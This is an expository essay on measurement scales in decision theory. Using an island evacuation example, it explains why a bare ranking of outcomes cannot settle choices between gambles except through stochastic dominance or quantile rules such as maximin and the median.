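# Ordinal and cardinal measures of a goal: what gives a goal function a meaningful unit and zero

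## What does a number attached to an outcome tell us?

A goal measure is a function that gives each possible outcome of a decision a number for how far that outcome attains a goal. The usual example is a utility function, which economists and philosophers use to represent how one person ranks or values outcomes. Two fields study such functions. Decision theory deals with how to choose, especially when the outcomes of choices are uncertain. Measurement theory deals with numbers attached to things of any kind, such as minerals, hot days or preferences, and separates what those numbers represent from what merely reflects the choice of scale. Decision rules multiply and add the values of outcomes, so whether their recommendations have any basis in the goal depends on the kind of scale used for those values.

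### Four outcomes and two plans

Suppose a rescue service must evacuate 100 people from an island. An outcome is a way things may turn out, described fully enough to include whatever matters to the one who chooses. Here there are four:

- A: nobody evacuated
- B: 70 people evacuated
- C: 90 people evacuated
- D: all 100 evacuated

The service ranks them in that order, from worst to best, and at first we know nothing else about its goal. It has two plans. Plan S yields B for certain. Plan G gives an even chance of D or A. Plan G is a gamble, an option with several possible outcomes, each with a stated probability. Some authors call this a "lottery" or "prospect".

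A ranking of this sort is a preference order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists two conditions for one. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, the agent also ranks C at least as high as A. Philosophers dispute both. For instance, a reasonable person arguably need not be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. A common defence of transitivity is that somebody with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left him with what he had at the start and less money. Neither condition causes trouble in the island example, since the outcomes differ only in how many people get off the island.

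Numbers can represent a ranking of a finite set of outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes and equal numbers for ties, exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. One way to assign them is to give each outcome the number of outcomes that rank no higher than it does, including itself. That gives A 1, B 2, C 3 and D 4, but 0, 1, 50 and 51 represent the same ranking just as well.

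The headcounts 0, 70, 90 and 100 are a good measure of people. Using them to measure the goal means claiming that the step from A to B does exactly seven times as much for the goal as the step from C to D, and nothing in the ranking supports that. A service charged with leaving nobody behind might regard the last ten people as the larger part of the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* recounts a case from 1738 in which Bernoulli raised the same difficulty about money. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 or nothing, but a pauper cannot, although the ducats are the same for both.

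### Ordinal, interval and ratio measures

The standard classification of scales grew out of a dispute in psychology over whether anyone can measure human sensation. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had argued about this for seven years, and one member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until somebody gave a meaning to the addition of sensations. Stevens (1946) answered the committee with a more liberal view in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He defined measurement as the assignment of numerals to things by rule, and held that different rules produce different kinds of scale. To tell the kinds apart, he asked which transformations leave a scale still able to serve its purpose, where a transformation replaces every number x on the scale with some f(x).

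Finishing places in a race form an ordinal measure. They record only who finished ahead of whom, not whether the winner led by a second or by ten minutes. The organisers could therefore print 1, 5 and 400 in place of 1, 2 and 3 without losing any information. Applying any strictly increasing function to an ordinal measure preserves its information in the same way, because the order stays the same.

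Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval measure. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes building one by putting mercury in a narrow glass tube, marking the level at which water freezes as 0 and the level at which it boils as 100, and reading intermediate temperatures from how far the mercury has expanded between the marks. Both marks are conventional, and Fahrenheit's scale has a different zero and unit. On that scale, 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 degrees. The two steps are still equal, at 18 degrees each, but 68 is not twice 50, although 20 is twice 10. The allowed transformations have the form ax + b with a greater than 0, which mathematicians call positive affine transformations. They change the unit (through a) and the zero (through b) but preserve the ratio of any two differences.

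For length, only the unit is a convention. A 19-centimetre pencil is 7.48 inches long, and an arm four times as long as the pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches. The zero is fixed because zero length is the absence of length. Length is therefore a ratio measure, and its allowed transformations have the form ax, where a is again greater than 0.

| Measure | Allowed replacement for x | Example | True on every version or on none | Depends on the version |
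|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function of x | finishing places | Ann finished ahead of Ben | Ann's place is twice as far from Ben's as Ben's is from Cem's |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in °C | Tuesday's rise was twice Monday's | Tuesday was twice as warm as Monday |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | length in cm | the arm is four times as long as the pencil | the pencil's length is a whole number |

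Economists often call the second and third kinds "cardinal". In what follows the word means an interval measure unless the text specifies otherwise.

Each richer type of scale needs a further procedure to justify it. For an ordinal scale, Stevens requires a procedure for telling which of two things has more of the property. An interval scale also needs one for telling when two differences are equal, and a ratio scale needs another for telling when two ratios are equal. With temperature, equal expansion of the mercury shows that two differences are equal. So far we have no such test for the rescue service. Narens (1981) points out that anyone who assumes a type of scale makes empirical assumptions about the thing measured. Calling a goal measure "interval" therefore means claiming that the goal's steps have comparable sizes.

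### When a claim about the numbers means something

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this classification into a test. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every allowed transformation of the scales involved. Suppose the maximum temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and 110 today, a ratio of 1.10. In centigrade the maxima are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15. "Today was 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" is therefore true in Fahrenheit and false in centigrade, so it fails the test. Ratios of temperature differences pass the test. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and centigrade.

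The test applies to whole statements, and Suppes and Zinnes warn against treating operations such as addition as permitted or forbidden in themselves. On an interval scale, the claim that two days' maximum temperatures add up to more than a third day's is meaningless, because its truth can depend on where the zero is. If the readings are 1, 2 and 2, the first two add up to 3, which exceeds 2. If we move the zero so that every reading drops by 1, the first two add up to 1, which does not exceed the third reading, now also 1. The claim that the mean maximum was higher in January than in February is meaningful, even though calculating a mean involves addition. Moving the zero changes both means by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. In the first comparison, it changes the sum of the two readings by twice as much as it changes the third reading.

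Suppes and Zinnes report a stricter view, which they attribute to Weitzenhoffer (1951), that a meaningful statement may use only arithmetic that matches a known physical operation. This would be a problem for goal measures, because we can't combine two outcomes the way we add lengths by laying rods end to end. Stevens had already argued that physical addition matters less than people suppose. He claimed that someone with three suitably built balances could make a set of standard weights without ever putting two weights in the same pan. The more permissive view has the better case here, because temperature measurement works well enough without a physical operation for adding temperatures. Suppes and Zinnes concede that their condition may be necessary but not sufficient. A statement can be unaffected by every change of scale and still fail another requirement, such as the requirement in classical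 mechanics that laws keep their form for a uniformly moving observer.

On the island, the ranking alone is enough to support the statement "D attains the goal better than C", but "The step from A to B is larger than the step from C to D" requires an interval measure. The ranking doesn't support taking a mean of the values either, and the most widely used rule for choosing between gambles compares means. Stevens was lenient about means of ordinal data in psychology because they often lead to fruitful results, but he warned that they are in error to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal.

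### Two ways to value a gamble

The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Expected utility theory recommends the option with the largest such sum. If we use the headcounts as values, without claiming they are the right ones, plan S is worth 1 × 70 = 70 and plan G is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the theory recommends S.

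Changing the unit and zero of u doesn't change which plan ranks higher. If we replace u with au + b, where a is positive, every expected utility becomes a times its old value plus b, because the probabilities in each gamble add up to 1. With a = 2 and b = 10, the two plans are worth 150 and 110, in the same order as before. The January and February case works the same way, with days in place of probabilities. An arbitrary increasing relabelling of the utilities, however, may change the order.

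Some people would turn down the gamble with the higher expected utility because they give special weight to how badly things may go. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, defends a rule on which this can be rational. Order the outcomes from worst to best, so that u₁ is the lowest value and uₙ the highest, and write Pᵢ for the probability of doing at least as well as outcome i. The risk-weighted sum is

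u₁ + R(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + R(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + R(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

where R, the risk function, is an increasing function that turns probabilities into weights, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1. The formula builds the gamble up from the bottom. The chooser is sure of u₁ at least. With probability P₂ he gets the further step from u₁ to u₂, with probability P₃ the step after that, and each step counts with the weight that R gives to the chance of getting it. If R(p) = p, the total is the expected utility, merely added up in a different order. If R(p) = p², a step that comes with probability one half counts for only a quarter of its size, and the chooser avoids risk.

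Plan G guarantees 0 and offers one step of 100 with probability 0.5. With R(p) = p², G is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25. With the opposite attitude to risk, R(p) = √p, G is worth about 70.7, slightly more than plan S, which is worth 70 under any R because it has no uncertain step.

Buchak's illustration has more steps. A man can take a dull, stable job worth 4 to him or join a start-up worth 1, 4, 6 or 7 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.01. The start-up guarantees him at least 1, and adds a step of 3 with probability 0.8, a further step of 2 with probability 0.3 and a final step of 1 with probability 0.01. Its expected utility is 1 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.01 = 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's 4. With R(p) = p², the sum becomes 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, well below the stable job's 4.

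We get the same total by multiplying each outcome's value by a weight and adding the results. An outcome's weight is R at the probability of doing at least that well, minus R at the probability of doing strictly better. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, prefers this version, partly because it makes two properties easy to see. If R is strictly increasing, every weight is positive, so improving any outcome improves the gamble. The weights also add up to 1, so changing the unit and zero leaves all comparisons between gambles intact, as with expected utility. Easwaran notes that Quiggin introduced the same formula in 1982 to describe how people actually choose. Buchak's claim is about how they may rationally choose.

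### Why economists were content with rankings

For about half of the last century, most economists considered numerical utility unnecessary. Their predecessors had derived the theory of consumer demand from the law of decreasing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. An ordinal measure cannot support this law because it only ranks outcomes, while the law compares differences in utility. For example, if no loaf, one loaf and two loaves have utilities of 0, 10 and 15, the first loaf adds 10 and the second adds 5. Squaring these values gives 0, 100 and 225, which keeps the same ranking, but now the first loaf adds 100 and the second adds 125.

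Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, trace the discovery that demand theory could do without the law. They follow the standard account, which credits Pareto (1909) with the first step and Slutsky (1915), Hicks and Allen (1934) and Hicks (1939) with completing the work. Demand theory doesn't need the law because a consumer gets whichever basket of goods he pays for, so he takes the highest-ranked basket he can afford. When prices or income change, the set of affordable baskets changes, and he chooses from the new set by the same ranking. Replacing the numbers attached to the baskets with any others that keep the same order leaves his choice unchanged, so the sizes of the numbers don't matter. Hicks concluded that "we start off from the indifference map alone; nothing more can be allowed". An indifference map is the consumer's ranking, with baskets he likes equally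 grouped together.

Ordinalists wanted to assume less, and they also wanted a theory based on evidence. A single choice of tea over coffee shows an observer which drink a person ranks higher, but not by how much. Pareto thought that a theory built on choices was more scientific for that reason. Baccelli and Mongin split ordinalism into three claims: utility numbers merely represent preferences, preferences merely order the options, and choices merely inform an observer about that order. The second claim does not follow from the first, because utility could merely represent preferences even if people also had preferences about differences, such as preferring D to C more strongly than B to A. Ordinalists ruled out such comparisons without showing that nobody makes them.

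Demand theory, in this form, concerns options whose results are certain. If the rescue service were choosing only among the guaranteed outcomes B, C and D, its ranking would be enough to decide, as the shopper's is. But plan G offers an even chance of A or D, which the ranking of A, B, C and D does not cover.

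## Why can a ranking not tell us which gamble to choose?

Someone who already knows which of plans S and G they prefer can choose without numbers. The rescue service has so far ranked only the outcomes, and it hopes to use that ranking to choose a plan. It would give each outcome a number, weight it by the outcome's probability, and take the plan with the higher total. This fails if the numbers express only a ranking, because many sets of numbers fit the same ranking and they lead to different choices.

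### Relabelling can reverse a choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory compares two gambles. The first offers an even chance of an outcome numbered 2 or an outcome numbered 4, and the second offers an even chance of 0 or 5. The first has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, which is all an ordinal measure records, but the second gamble now has the higher mean, 5 against 3.

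The same thing happens on the island. With the headcounts as values, the sure plan S beat the gamble G by 70 to 50. Squaring the headcounts gives 0, 4,900, 8,100 and 10,000, which represent the same ranking. S is now worth 4,900 and G is worth 5,000, so G now beats S.

Squaring favours the gamble because it stretches the top of the scale more than the bottom. Han (2014), in *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty*, gives the general reason, known as Jensen's inequality. If f is strictly convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards like that of squaring, then the mean of f(u) is greater than f of the mean of u whenever the outcome is uncertain. So if we apply f to all the values, any sure outcome valued only slightly above a gamble's original mean will have a lower value than the gamble's new mean.

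### Everything turns on the value of B

To see how much the ranking leaves open, let u(A) = 0 and u(D) = 1. Fixing two values in this way only sets the zero and the unit, so it affects no choice. Write b for u(B). All the ranking says about b is that it lies between 0 and 1. (The value of C lies between b and 1, and doesn't matter here because neither plan can lead to C.)

Plan S is worth b. Plan G guarantees 0 and adds a step of size 1 with probability one half, so it is worth R(1/2), where R is the risk function. The service should therefore choose S if b is greater than R(1/2) and G if b is smaller.

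Under expected utility, R(1/2) is 1/2, and b may be higher or lower. If the service mainly wants to avoid leaving most people on the island, evacuating 70 people achieves nearly all it wants, and b is close to 1. If it wants above all to leave nobody behind, b is close to 0. Both goals rank the four outcomes in the same order.

Knowing the service's attitude to risk would not be enough to choose a plan from the ranking. R is strictly increasing, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1, so R(1/2) lies strictly between 0 and 1, and b can be above or below it. A more cautious risk function lowers the value that b has to exceed, and a bolder one raises it. The table shows which plan wins for three risk functions and four sets of numbers that all fit the ranking.

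| Numbers used for the outcomes | b | R(p) = p, so R(1/2) = 0.5 | R(p) = p², so R(1/2) = 0.25 | R(p) = √p, so R(1/2) ≈ 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| square roots of the headcounts | 0.84 | S | S | S |
| headcounts | 0.70 | S | S | G |
| squares of the headcounts | 0.49 | G | S | G |
| fourth powers of the headcounts | 0.24 | G | G | G |

Both plans appear in every column. Knowing R exactly would still leave the choice open until we knew b.

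In Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Alice and Bob would each rather have $50 than a coin flip between $100 and nothing, but for different reasons. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but he prefers to be sure of getting something. On a scale where nothing is 0 and $100 is 1, $50 is near 1 for Alice and at 1/2 for Bob. Bob turns down the coin flip because R(1/2), the weight he gives to a 1/2 chance of winning, is less than 1/2.

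Better odds do not help much either. Suppose we modify plan G so that it evacuates everybody with probability p and nobody otherwise. It is then worth R(p), and for every p strictly between 0 and 1, b could still be higher or lower than R(p). Even at p = 0.99, an expected utility maximiser should choose S if b is 0.995. If R is also continuous, it takes every value between 0 and 1, so for each b the two plans tie at some p, but we cannot work out that p from the ranking. This argument fails only if R(1/2) is 0 or 1, as it is for people who consider only the worst or only the best possible outcome. Their rules are among those that need only a ranking.

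### What a ranking does settle

Some choices between gambles are easy even with a bare ranking. Let plan H yield an even chance of B or D. It can't do worse than plan S, which yields B, and it may do better. It also beats plan G, since it has the same chance of D and yields B where G yields A. We can set out all three plans by their chances of doing at least as well as each outcome:

| Plan | At least A | At least B | At least C | At least D |
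|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: B for certain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G: even chance of D or A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H: even chance of D or B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to yield that outcome or a better one, and for at least one outcome it is more likely to. H dominates S and G. Neither S nor G dominates the other, because S is more likely to yield B or better and G is more likely to yield C or better. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, forms of this idea go back to 1932, but most of its development in economics, finance and other fields began in 1969–1970.

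Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, explains why most decision theorists accept that a dominating gamble is at least as good as the one it dominates. Suppose you can win a scooter by betting on a card drawn from a shuffled deck. One bet wins if the card is red and the other wins if it is a club. The red bet does worse if a club comes up. But a bet on clubs has the same chance of winning as a bet on diamonds, and the red bet does at least as well as the diamond bet whichever card you draw. If only the chances matter, the red bet is therefore at least as good as the club bet. You don't need to know how much the scooter is worth to reach this conclusion, only that it is better than nothing.

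A ranking of outcomes reaches exactly as far as stochastic dominance. All numberings that fit the ranking agree about two gambles only if one gamble dominates the other or both give the same chances of every outcome. To prove it, list the possible outcomes of both gambles together from worst to best, with values u₁ to uₙ. Let Pᵢ be the first gamble's chance of doing at least as well as outcome i, and Qᵢ the second gamble's chance. If we build up both expected utilities step by step from u₁ and subtract, we get

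(P₂ − Q₂)(u₂ − u₁) + (P₃ − Q₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + (Pₙ − Qₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Every step uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁ is positive, whatever numbers we use. If the first gamble dominates, none of the differences Pᵢ − Qᵢ is negative and at least one is positive, so the total is positive on every numbering. If the two gambles have the same chances throughout, the total is always zero.

If neither of these holds, the first gamble has the better chance of reaching some outcome j or better, and the second has the better chance of reaching some other outcome k or better. A step function at j gives 0 to every outcome worse than j and 1 to j and everything better. A gamble's expected value is then its chance of reaching j or better, so the first gamble has the higher expected value. A step function at k gives the second gamble the higher expected value. On the island, a step at B gives 1 if at least 70 people get off and 0 otherwise,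 so the expected value is 1 for S and 0.5 for G. A step at D gives 1 only if everybody gets off, so the expected value is 0 for S and 0.5 for G.

These step functions do not quite fit the ranking, because they give equal values to some outcomes that are ranked differently. We can fix this by making the flat parts rise very slightly. With the values 0, 0.98, 0.99 and 1 for A to D, plan S is worth 0.98 and plan G is worth 0.5. With 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1, they are worth 0.01 and 0.5. In general, we make step j large and the others so small that together they cannot change the sign of the total.

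*Geometric Formalization of First-Order Stochastic Dominance in N Dimensions* (2025) gives a proof of the part about step functions that the proof assistant Lean has checked. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) approximates an arbitrary increasing function by functions with finitely many steps. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) defines dominance as agreement among all increasing functions.

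The argument also works for risk-weighted sums. We replace each Pᵢ − Qᵢ with R(Pᵢ) − R(Qᵢ), which has the same sign because R is strictly increasing, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. So a cautious chooser and a bold one who know only their rankings of the outcomes can decide between exactly the same pairs of gambles.

Economists rely on this result when they have only people's rankings. For example, a planner who assigns school places by lottery may know which schools each child prefers but not by how much. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) shows that such a planner can confidently say which of two lotteries is better for a child exactly when one stochastically dominates the other. *Stochastic dominance in an ordinal world* (Spector, Leshno and Ben Horin, 1996) developed dominance rules for managers with ordinal data, because the existing rules applied to variables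 such as income and rates of return.

The result depends on a complete ranking. Russell describes Inga, who wants good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere to write in, but can't compare having only the coffee with having only the atmosphere. One café gives her both with probability 2/3, but is closed with probability 1/3, which wastes most of her day. The other gives her both, only the coffee or only the atmosphere, each with probability 1/3. For each single outcome, the first café is at least as likely to yield something at least that good. Yet if a wasted day is bad enough, the second café is clearly better. The usual definition fails here because it leaves out the chance of getting at least one of the two things she wants, which is 2/3 at the first café and 1 at the second. Russell instead compares the chances of every set of outcomes that, for each outcome in it, also contains everything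 at least as good. With a complete ranking of finitely many outcomes, this is equivalent to the usual definition.

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that dominance can settle far more choices than it seems to. His argument concerns people who care about the total value in the world, most of which is very uncertain and unaffected by their present choice. Adding the same independent uncertainty to two options can make one dominate the other when neither did before. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* contains a theorem that, for any finite set of gambles, some background risk would lead everyone who respects dominance to prefer gambles with higher expected values.

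This does not make the ranking of A, B, C and D sufficient on its own. Before the service can add a background value to the value of an outcome, it must know, for instance, whether getting D instead of B makes up for a given loss elsewhere, and the ranking doesn't provide that information. Tarsney therefore assumes that the total value is the sum of the option's value and the background value. He points out that this assumption can be based on a ranking, provided that the ranking covers all combinations of the two and meets certain conditions. Such a ranking contains much more information than a ranking of the four outcomes.

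### The missing information is about ratios of differences

Setting u(A) at 0 and u(D) at 1 was harmless for expected utility because the probabilities in each gamble add up to 1. The weights w₁ to wₙ in a risk-weighted sum add up to 1 too. If we replace every uᵢ with auᵢ + k, where a is positive, a gamble worth V is therefore worth

w₁(au₁ + k) + … + wₙ(auₙ + k) = a(w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ) + k(w₁ + … + wₙ) = aV + k

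Under risk weighting, the proof also requires the weights to stay the same. They do, because they depend on the probabilities and the order of the outcomes, and that order doesn't change when a is positive. Easwaran shows that the scale of R is a convention in the same way. If we replace R with a positive multiple of itself plus a constant, and recalculate the weights from the new R, the value of every gamble is multiplied by the same positive number.

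The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates such a change of scale with three holidays. If Amsterdam has the value 0 and Cardiff 1, and Bangkok is as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has the value 3/4. If we give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and on both scales Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

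Only changes to a measure's unit and zero preserve its ranking of all gambles. Suppose that two measures, u and v, rank all gambles the same way under expected utility, including ties. We can rescale both so that A has the value 0 and D has the value 1 without changing these rankings. If u gives B the value b, then a gamble with probability b of D, and A otherwise, ties with B under u. The two must also tie under v, so v gives B the value b too. The same reasoning applies to C and any other outcome between A and D, so the rescaled measures are identical. The original measures can therefore differ only in their unit and zero. If R is continuous and the same for both measures, the proof also works for risk-weighted sums, with a probability p chosen so that R(p) = b.

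The number b is a ratio of differences:

b = (u(B) − u(A)) / (u(D) − u(A))

The ratio b compares the step from A to B with the whole distance from A to D. It stays the same when we change the unit or the zero, but squaring the headcounts changed it from 0.7 to 0.49. With four outcomes there are two such ratios to find, one for B and one for C, and with n outcomes there are n − 2.

An expected utility maximiser should choose plan S exactly when going from nobody to 70 people does more for the goal than going from 70 to 100. With R(p) = p², the first step need only be more than a third as large as the second, and with R(p) = √p it must be more than about 2.4 times as large. Such comparisons of step size are meaningful on an interval measure. Tarsney notes that any theory that ranks options by expected value has to assume such a measure, whereas stochastic dominance depends only on order. Under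 expected utility, the service can choose without the exact ratio if it knows which step is larger.

Choosing between S and G does not require a meaningful zero, because moving the zero adds the same amount to both plans. Some other kinds of decisions do require one.

### Why not simply use convenient numbers?

Someone might argue that the service has to decide somehow, and that ranks are as good as any other numbers. If A, B, C and D have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, plan S has an expected utility of 2 and plan G has 2.5, so the service should gamble.

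This choice depends on the presence of C in the list, although neither plan can lead to C. Suppose the service removes C because the boats can't carry exactly 90 people. The ranks of A, B and D are then 1, 2 and 3, and the two plans tie at 2. Suppose instead that the service keeps C and adds two more outcomes that neither plan can produce, 40 and 50 people evacuated. B then has rank 4 and D has rank 6, so plan S is worth 4, plan G is worth 3.5, and the ranks now favour S. In general, ranks favour S when the list has more outcomes between A and B than between B and D, and G when it has fewer. The goal, the plans and their probabilities are the same in all these cases.

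Not knowing the values of B and C doesn't justify using ranks in their place, because averaging over the possible values gives results that depend on what else is in the list and on the scale we use. Suppose we know only the order of B and C, and treat every pair of values between 0 and 1 in that order as equally likely. The average is then 1/3 for B and 2/3 for C, the same values that ranks give on this scale. Without C, however, the average for B is 1/2. The scale matters too. If b, the value of B, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its average is 1/2, but if the square root of b is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the average of b is 1/3.

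Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2015), in *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions*, study a method that doesn't depend on the length of the list. It gives every preference between two outcomes the same strength, so one gamble beats another if it is more likely to yield the better outcome of the two. These strengths cannot be differences on a single scale. If the step from A to B has strength 1 and the step from B to D has strength 1, the step from A to D should have strength 2, but the method makes it 1. The resulting preferences between gambles may form a cycle, even though the ranking of outcomes does not.

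Any numbers the service picks will set a value of b, and b determines which plan it should choose: a sure evacuation of 70 people or an even chance that nobody gets off. If the service picked its numbers only because they are easy to write down, it has no more reason to choose one plan than the other. It might have a better reason, such as the view that each further person evacuated contributes equally to the goal, in which case headcounts are the right values and b is 0.7. That view is a judgment about the sizes of the steps between outcomes, and it needs a defence that the ranking cannot provide.

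## Which rules for choosing under risk need only a ranking?

The rescue service could use a rule that doesn't require the missing numbers, such as choosing the plan with the better worst case. At worst, plan S evacuates 70 people and plan G evacuates nobody, so the service chooses S whether the value of B is 0.7 or 0.24.

### Worst cases, best cases and quantiles

This rule is called maximin. Its opposite, maximax, is to choose the option with the best possible outcome, which here is plan G. Both rules need only the ranking and a list of which outcomes are possible. They ignore how probable those outcomes are, which makes them extreme. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, points out that a maximin chooser would not invest or drive. If plan G had a 99.9999% chance of evacuating everybody and otherwise evacuated nobody, a maximin chooser would still choose plan S.

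Quantile rules are less extreme than maximin and maximax. A gamble's α-quantile, for α between 0 and 1, is the first outcome at which the running total of probabilities, added from the worst outcome to the best, reaches α. If a plan yields A with probability 0.1, B with 0.3, C with 0.4 and D with 0.2, the running totals are 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, so the 0.25-quantile is B and the 0.5-quantile, or median, is C. *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski 1986), a working paper that became a journal article in 1988, proposed fixing α and choosing the option with the highest α-quantile. Rostek treats maximin and maximax as the two ends of this family, with α at 0 and 1.

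Relabelling the outcomes cannot change such a choice, because the calculation adds probabilities, not values. If we square the headcounts, the running totals stay the same and the median is still C, now labelled 8,100. An increasing relabelling also preserves the order of any two options' quantiles.

Another ordinal rule fixes an outcome instead of a probability. The chooser sets a threshold and maximises the chance of reaching it. If the threshold is 70 people, plan S reaches it for certain and plan G with probability 0.5, so S wins. If the threshold is 100 people, G wins by 0.5 to 0. Manski traces this rule back to Cramér in 1930. He also reports Arrow's observation that it amounts to maximising expected utility with a value of 1 for every outcome that passes the threshold and 0 for the rest. The rule is ordinal provided that the threshold is relabelled along with the outcomes. A threshold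 value of 80 admits only C and D when the values are headcounts, but it also admits B when they are squares of headcounts. (A threshold can serve as a zero for a goal measure too, which matters for other decisions.)

Under a quantile rule, α expresses the chooser's attitude to risk. Manski calls one gamble riskier than another if there is some threshold where, for any outcome below it, the first gamble is at least as likely to end up that low or lower, and for any outcome above it, the first is at least as likely to end up higher. Plan G is riskier than plan S by this definition. A person with a higher α is more willing to take the riskier of two such gambles, and the choice switches from S to G at α = 0.5. The definition uses only the order of the outcomes, so it applies to careers as well as to sums of money. In expected utility theory, economists describe caution by how sharply the utility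 function bends, which a ranking does not determine.

### Why so little else is left

Among risk-weighted sums, only the quantile rules are ordinal. If R(p) lies strictly between 0 and 1 for some p, relabelling B can reverse the choice between plan S and a chance p of evacuating everybody, as we saw. An ordinal rule therefore requires an R that jumps from 0 to 1. Each step up the ranking then counts fully if the probability of reaching it is high enough, and otherwise not at all. The total is therefore the value of a single outcome, a quantile. For the median, a step counts when the probability of reaching it is more than one half.

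For the same reason, a rule that mixes the worst and best cases needs more than a ranking. Hurwicz (1951) proposed valuing an option at a fixed fraction c of its best outcome plus 1 − c of its worst. This sets R(p) = c for every p between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the rule values plans S and G exactly as expected utility does, so squaring the headcounts reverses its choice too. Maximin and maximax each need only a ranking, but a mixture of them depends on where the other outcomes lie between the best and the worst. Rostek notes that the mixture also keeps the main defect of both, since it considers which outcomes are possible but not how probable they are.

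Other rules might not take the form of risk-weighted sums at all. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, report that Chambers (2009) considered every procedure for summarising a probability distribution over numbers by a single number. He imposed three conditions:

- *Ordinal covariance*: if we relabel the outcomes by a strictly increasing continuous function, the summary changes by the same function.
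- *Monotonicity*: a gamble that stochastically dominates another never gets a lower number.
- *Lower semicontinuity*: a technical condition that limits how the summary may jump.

Only quantiles satisfy all three. Fadina and colleagues derive quantiles from a single, slightly stronger condition, which also covers relabellings that are flat in places, giving some different outcomes the same label. This condition implies monotonicity, so they do not need to assume it.

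A coin flip between 0 and 100 illustrates the main idea of their proof. Suppose a procedure summarises it as 40. Relabelling every number x between 0 and 100 as x²/100 leaves 0 and 100 unchanged, so the coin flip is the same and its summary must still be 40. But ordinality requires the summary to become 40²/100 = 16. The same argument rules out any summary strictly between two neighbouring possible outcomes.

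Next, suppose a gamble is equally likely to yield any number from 0 to 1, and the procedure summarises it as 0.3, which is its 0.3-quantile. Relabelling the outcomes can turn this gamble into any other bounded gamble whose possible outcomes leave no gaps. The summary is relabelled in the same way, so it is the 0.3-quantile of the new gamble too. The rest of the proof extends this result to gambles with gaps.

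Gaps can leave a plan with two medians, as in plan G. Its running total reaches exactly 0.5 at A, so A is its lower median and D its upper median, and a median chooser needs a convention for choosing between them. Manski's definition gives A. Averaging A and D isn't allowed, for the reason we saw with the coin flip.

Fadina and colleagues also state the result for preferences between gambles with numerical outcomes. Suppose a person's preferences are complete and transitive and depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose also that she considers every gamble equally as good as some sure outcome, and that continuously relabelling the outcomes never reverses her comparisons if it keeps the outcomes in order, even if it merges some of them. Then she must rank gambles by a quantile, except in the odd cases where she prefers lower quantiles or is indifferent between all gambles. The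 result doesn't cover the threshold rule, because under that rule some gambles have no equally good sure outcome. For example, a 50% chance of reaching the threshold is better than any certain failure and worse than any certain success.

Rostek assumes less, because she does not take probabilities as given. She considers a person's preferences between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Two of her five axioms require that these preferences form a ranking and that the person is not indifferent between all acts. A third ensures that adding the same event to two others never strictly reverses which of them the person treats as more likely, and a fourth is a continuity condition. The central axiom requires every act to have a pivotal event whose outcome determines the act's value. Outcomes elsewhere can change without affecting that value, as long as those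 above the pivotal outcome do not fall below it and those below do not rise above it. Given a technical condition on the set of outcomes, a person satisfies all five axioms exactly when they maximise some quantile α of utility, where the utility function only ranks outcomes. If α is strictly between 0 and 1, the person's choices also uniquely determine α and their probabilities.

### What a median chooser gives up

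The usual way to discover someone's probabilities is to ask which of two events they would rather bet on. Rostek could not use this method, because someone who chooses by the median outcome is indifferent between a 30% and a 20% chance of the same prize, since the median outcome in both cases is not winning.

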